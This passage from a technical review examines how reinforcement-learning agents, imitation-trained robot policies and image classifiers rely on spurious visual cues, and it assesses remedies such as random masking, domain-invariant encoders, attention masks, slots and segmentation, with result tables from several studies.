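| Senapati and Hanna | new versions of 40 irrelevant variables | not by design, though 20 of them reflected the agent's actions |
| Horsch and colleagues | new levels, with new scenery and layouts | yes, to an unmeasured extent, because scenery can identify a training level |
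| Brown and Berseth | new colours, textures, lighting and camera positions | partly, because an object's colour showed the agent where to act |
| Yoon and colleagues | new colours and numbers of objects | none that the study planted |
| Nishimoto and Matsubara | none | not tested |

Procgen comes closest to testing the observational overfitting that Song and colleagues described. But its layouts change along with the scenery, so a lower score can also mean that the agent lacks a general skill. The new levels in standard CoinRun also can't reveal whether an agent has only learned to run to the right.

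None of these studies added a cue that predicted reward throughout training and then broke the correlation. The maze of Hüyük and colleagues, where the door's colour reveals its position, would suit this test. A mask trained on reward should keep the colour because it helps the agent earn reward. SegDAC's tokens and SLATE's slots would probably contain it as well, since it belongs to the door. Recolouring the door at random during training would break the correlation, but the designer would need to suspect the colour beforehand.

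## Evidence from imitation-trained robots and image classifiers

Researchers deliberately add spurious cues more often in studies of imitation learning than in studies of reward-trained agents. In imitation learning, a network trains on recorded demonstrations by a person or a trained agent. It learns to output the demonstrator's action for each image, much as an image classifier learns to output the label for each photograph, and it never receives a reward.

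This makes the evidence indirect. A reinforcement-learning agent can create a spurious correlation through its own behavior, as in policy confounding, but it also loses reward whenever a cue misleads it during training. A network trained by imitation doesn't act during training, so its correlations come only from the data and it never encounters the consequences of following the wrong cue. Shortcuts may be more severe in these models, and effect sizes may not carry over to agents trained on reward. An advantage of imitation is that an experimenter who makes the recordings can control exactly which cue goes with which action.

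### Causal confusion and random masking

In imitation learning, causal confusion means relying on features that accompany the demonstrator's actions without causing them. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that a network with this problem typically predicts the recorded actions accurately but performs poorly once it has to act. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms. A driving network that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. A network that receives its recent history can learn to repeat its last action, which is the subject of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020).

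De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine identified the general problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). To find a good mask, their method splits the observation into separate factors, trains a policy that can work with different subsets of them, and tries the subsets in the environment to see which works best. Pfrommer and colleagues chose the mask by changing the system's starting state, and proved that under certain assumptions their method never hides a variable that influences the demonstrator. Both teams tested their methods in fairly simple settings.

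In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) looked for a remedy that needs only recorded demonstrations. Their opening example is Pong, with the score counters as the spurious cue. A network trained on ordinary frames played badly whether the counters were visible or covered, while one trained with the counters covered played well in both cases.

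Their method, OREO (object-aware regularisation), doesn't need to know that the counters are the problem:

1. An image-compression network turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors and matches each one to the nearest of 512 shared codes. Cells that show similar things, such as parts of the background, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. At each training step, the program keeps or drops each code with equal probability and blanks every cell whose code it has dropped.
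3. The policy has to predict the demonstrator's action from the remaining cells.

The mask changes constantly, so the policy cannot depend on any single object always being visible. Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with a planted cue, the previous action printed as a number in the corner of the frame. The demonstrations came from a DQN agent. The table shows human-normalised scores averaged over eight training runs, with and without the printed number.

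| Training method | With printed action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| Blanking random square patches of the image | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Dropping random single features | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| Dropping random blocks of neighbouring features | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

OREO did best in both versions, but adding the planted number lowered its score by 9.3 points and that of plain copying by 8.8. It already led plain copying by about 32 points without the number. OREO therefore improves copying in general, perhaps by weakening the influence of natural cues such as the score counters, but these averages are little evidence that it protects against the planted number. The averages also depend heavily on a few games. With the planted number, OREO's median score was 51.2%, against 49.8% for dropping blocks and 44.1% for plain copying.

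In principle, random masking could weaken the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle would sometimes disappear while the ball stayed visible. However, Park and colleagues observed that the paddles in Pong receive the same or similar codes, so a mask that hides the opponent's paddle may often hide the player's too. Park and colleagues tested only against the normal opponent, and Lazy Enemy did not exist in 2021.

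### Robots that follow the camera view

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. In a simulator, they told three such models to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

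Xing and colleagues attribute this to how the collection was assembled. Separate teams recorded its parts, and each part has few camera positions, backgrounds and tasks. The parts differ so much that the background or viewpoint can identify which part an image comes from and so narrow down the task.

Their analysis measures the connection between a relevant factor u, such as the object's position, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint:

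normalised mutual information = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

I(u, v) is the information, in bits, that the two factors share, and the entropy H measures how varied a factor is. For two equally large datasets that share no positions and no viewpoints, the result is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of four entropies, one for each factor in each dataset. With one position and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the position. With four positions and four viewpoints in each dataset, all equally common, C is 8 and the result is one third.

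The fall is less reassuring than it looks, because I(u, v) is exactly one bit in both cases. Extra variety leaves more positions possible, but the viewpoint still identifies the dataset every time and so rules out half of them.

According to a second result, the measure's upper limit falls to zero once both datasets cover the same values. This cannot be right in general, because although shared values help, their proportions also matter. Suppose both datasets contain positions A and B and viewpoints A and B, but one uses position A and viewpoint A 90% of the time each, and the other uses them 10% of the time each. The stated limit is zero, but the actual value is about 0.32.

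The experiments support the practical advice. In simulation, greater variety within each dataset and smaller differences between datasets generally reduced reliance on the shortcut. But added variety hurt when it introduced a new correlation. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, one model's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

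They measured the problem with a new score, the shortcut degree, which is the average of ratings that a person gives after watching a video of each attempt. An attempt gets 1 if the robot clearly does the task that the irrelevant cue suggests, 0.5 if its behaviour is mixed or unclear, and 0 if it tries to follow the instruction, even if it fails. Like the misplaced coin in CoinRun, the score distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from failing at the right one. It works only when the experimenter knows which wrong action the cue should produce.

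In an experiment with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues recorded one object only from the left camera and another only from the right, then swapped the cameras. π₀, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets, had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, reduced the shortcut degree to 0 and raised success to 75%. Generating artificial views from the other camera reduced the shortcut degree to 0.15 and raised success to 55%.

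Another experiment used a segmentation model to cut objects out of the recordings and paste them into one another's scenes. The shortcut degree on the real robot fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. The object masks were used to edit the training data, and the robot still received the full image.

### Removing the viewpoint without an object mask

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to test an alternative remedy called DILL. It begins with two video encoders. One learns to give similar outputs for the same clip when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes. The other learns to recognise those changes regardless of what the clip shows. A penalty discourages the two encoders from carrying the same information.

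The robot's policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames (the "lookahead" in the title). It acts on this prediction and on a representation of the current scene that training has made less similar to the second encoder's output. Neither encoder runs once the robot is deployed.

Kim and colleagues trained the robot on five simulated tasks viewed only from the left and five viewed only from the right, then swapped the views for the test. A shortcut degree of 0.73 means that in roughly 73% of attempts, the robot did a task it had been trained on from that camera view instead of the one in its instruction.

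| Policy | Success, original views | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Also trained on altered images from other datasets | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Also predicts ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without lookahead | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |

DILL almost eliminated this shortcut without giving the policy a masked image. The version without lookahead had an even lower shortcut degree, so lookahead was not responsible for the reduction. It mainly helped the robot perform the original tasks. Real-robot results were similar, with a shortcut degree of 0.47 for plain copying and 0 for both DILL and a version that predicted the current state instead of the future.

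The second row seems to contradict the experiments by Xing and colleagues, in which artificial camera views succeeded. The results probably differ because Xing and colleagues altered the recordings that contained the correlation, whereas Kim and colleagues altered earlier training data from other sources. Their later recordings still tied each task to one view, and plain imitation did not discourage the policy from using that view as a cue.

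Kim and colleagues also tested how well simple classifiers could identify viewpoint, lighting and image noise from the policy's internal features. The classifiers were 64.4% accurate with the plain policy and 25.4% accurate with DILL, where guessing would give 21.7%.

A robot can have a low shortcut degree and still be unreliable. In roughly a third of the swapped attempts, full DILL neither succeeded nor did the suggested task. On a separate benchmark, its success rate fell from 81.6% to 2.9% when the wording of the instructions changed, while the strongest competing model still reached 70.5%.

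DILL also requires someone to specify which kinds of change to ignore, and viewpoint was one of them. Segmentation masks helped replace backgrounds in part of its early training data. The method would probably not remove the Pong shortcut, which doesn't depend on viewpoint or background.

### Masks that guide attention

Another remedy uses masks during training and discards them afterwards. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to mark the parts of an image that matter for a given instruction, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it has to lift. People created the network's training examples by selecting regions in one frame, and software extended the selection through the video.

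While the robot model learns from demonstrations, the method compares the model's attention to each part of the image with the mask and penalises the difference:

total loss = error in the copied action + λ × average squared difference between attention and mask

λ sets the penalty's strength. When the two parts of the loss push the model's weights in opposing directions, the program removes the conflicting part of the mask's contribution. Such conflicts occurred in 11,152 of 20,000 steps in one training run, and training became unstable without the correction. After training, the robot uses the ordinary image, so the method lacks the guarantee that deleting pixels provides.

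The simulated tests covered eight tasks, with 500 demonstrations each. In the changed scenes, three to five unrelated objects with random materials lay on the tabletop. The real-robot tests used five tasks, including assembling a lamp and folding cloth, with 30 attempts in each condition. The table gives average success rates across tasks.

| Model | Normal scene, plain training | Extra objects, plain training | Normal scene, with masks | Extra objects, with masks |
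|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 27% | 65% | 50% |
| π₀.₅ | 83% | 41% | 88% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 53% | 89% | 79% |
| π₀.₅ on a real robot | 60% | 27% | 69% | 53% |

The gain is large and consistent across four models. In one real-robot task, the changed scene had an open cabinet door instead of extra objects. But the tests measure resistance to distraction, not reliance on a planted cue, because the extra objects were absent from training and could not have predicted any action. Sun and colleagues also did not include a comparison with models trained among random clutter.

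The overlap between π₀.₅'s attention and human-drawn masks reportedly rose from 0.17 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the penalty worked but, as with saliency maps, it doesn't show how the model uses what it attends to.

Unlike the Atari masks, which keep every detected object, these masks keep only what people consider relevant to the instruction, so they can direct the model away from a misleading object. In Pong, the people drawing the masks would have to decide whether to keep the opponent's paddle, which is both a spurious and a causal cue.

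### Slots under changed lighting, clutter and layouts

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared slots with two common ways of describing an image. Global features summarise the whole image in one vector, and dense features describe it as a grid of patches. The policies learned from demonstrations while the image encoders stayed fixed.

The study's slot model, DINOSAUR*, compresses the dense features of the DINOv2 encoder into ten slots. A second version, DINOSAUR-Rob*, learned its slots from robot videos instead of everyday photographs. Theia is a strong encoder with dense features. The table shows success rates in the altered scenes.

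| Encoder | Simulation: new objects | Simulation: new textures | Simulation: new lighting | Real robot: new objects | Real robot: new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (dense) | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia (dense) | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOSAUR* (slots) | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOSAUR-Rob* (slots) | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

DINOv2 and DINOSAUR* give the closest comparison because they share an encoder. Slots helped the simulated robot handle changes in texture and lighting but made it more vulnerable to new objects. The comparison is imperfect because DINOSAUR* also passes information between frames and had extra training on photographs.

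Chapin and colleagues traced the weakness to slot merging. When a scene contains more objects than the slots can separate, features of a new object end up in the slot that holds the target or the gripper. When they retrained the policy with different numbers of slots, success in scenes with new objects rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with 20. But success in the normal scenes fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with 20, possibly because the extra slots split useful objects into parts.

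Chapin and colleagues also tried outlines from SAM, the segmentation model behind SegDAC, and the policy failed to learn. This is weak evidence against segmentation, because their version described each object's appearance but left out its position. SegDAC supplied the position and learned well. They also found that the outlines changed erratically between frames.

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), Li, Chapin and colleagues tested new layouts rather than new appearances. A simulated arm learned from 1,000 demonstrations to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. With the same policy network and goal information, the arm succeeded 55.0% of the time using slots, 32.6% using a global feature and 31.7% using a coarse grid of patches. The grid had 32 vectors and the slots had 14, so the number of vectors doesn't explain the difference.

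A finer grid scored only 1%, but memory limits restricted its policy to a single input frame and a single planned step, so that result is weak evidence about dense features. The slot model had also received extra training, so the division into objects may not account for the whole gain.

The gap shows that slots helped the policy handle new positions, but they may simply have made the cube easier to locate. Li and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that global features encourage shortcuts. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they randomized the cube and target positions in both training and testing, and neither planted a misleading cue nor changed the scene's appearance.

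When the task was to stack one cube on another, the robot using slots succeeded in only 5.3% of attempts. In 72% of attempts, it never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues say this happened because the approaching arm blocked the camera's view of the cube and the slots had no memory of where the cube had been.

### Masking the background of a photograph

The most direct test of background masking comes from image classification. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM). It shares only its name with the Atari study by Blüml and colleagues and involves no agents or rewards.

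The method needs no additional training. A segmentation model outlines every object in a photograph. For each outline, the program can grey out the rest of the image, crop to the object and enlarge the result. It then chooses the region most likely to show the main object, and a standard classifier labels that region.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs with misleading backgrounds or accompanying objects. Masks improved accuracy on every dataset and raised it to 100% in one test on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures. On a harder set with unusual backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5% with masks from a segmentation model and 71.5% with masks from a slot model. The segmentation models also traced objects much more accurately. In crowded artificial scenes, SAM scored 69.7 out of 100 for mask fit, while the best slot model scored 29.9.

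Choosing the right region remains difficult. One of the study's two selection rules picks the region where the classifier gives the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing that label beforehand. Rubinstein and colleagues use this rule to test how good the masked images are, not as a practical method. Near-perfect accuracy therefore indicates what masking can achieve once something else has identified the main object.

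A classifier can also discard far more of an image than an agent can. The label usually depends on one object, and its position hardly matters, so isolating that object removes misleading neighbouring objects as well as the background. Isolating the ball in Pong the same way would produce an enlarged picture of it but lose its position on the court, which the agent needs to play.
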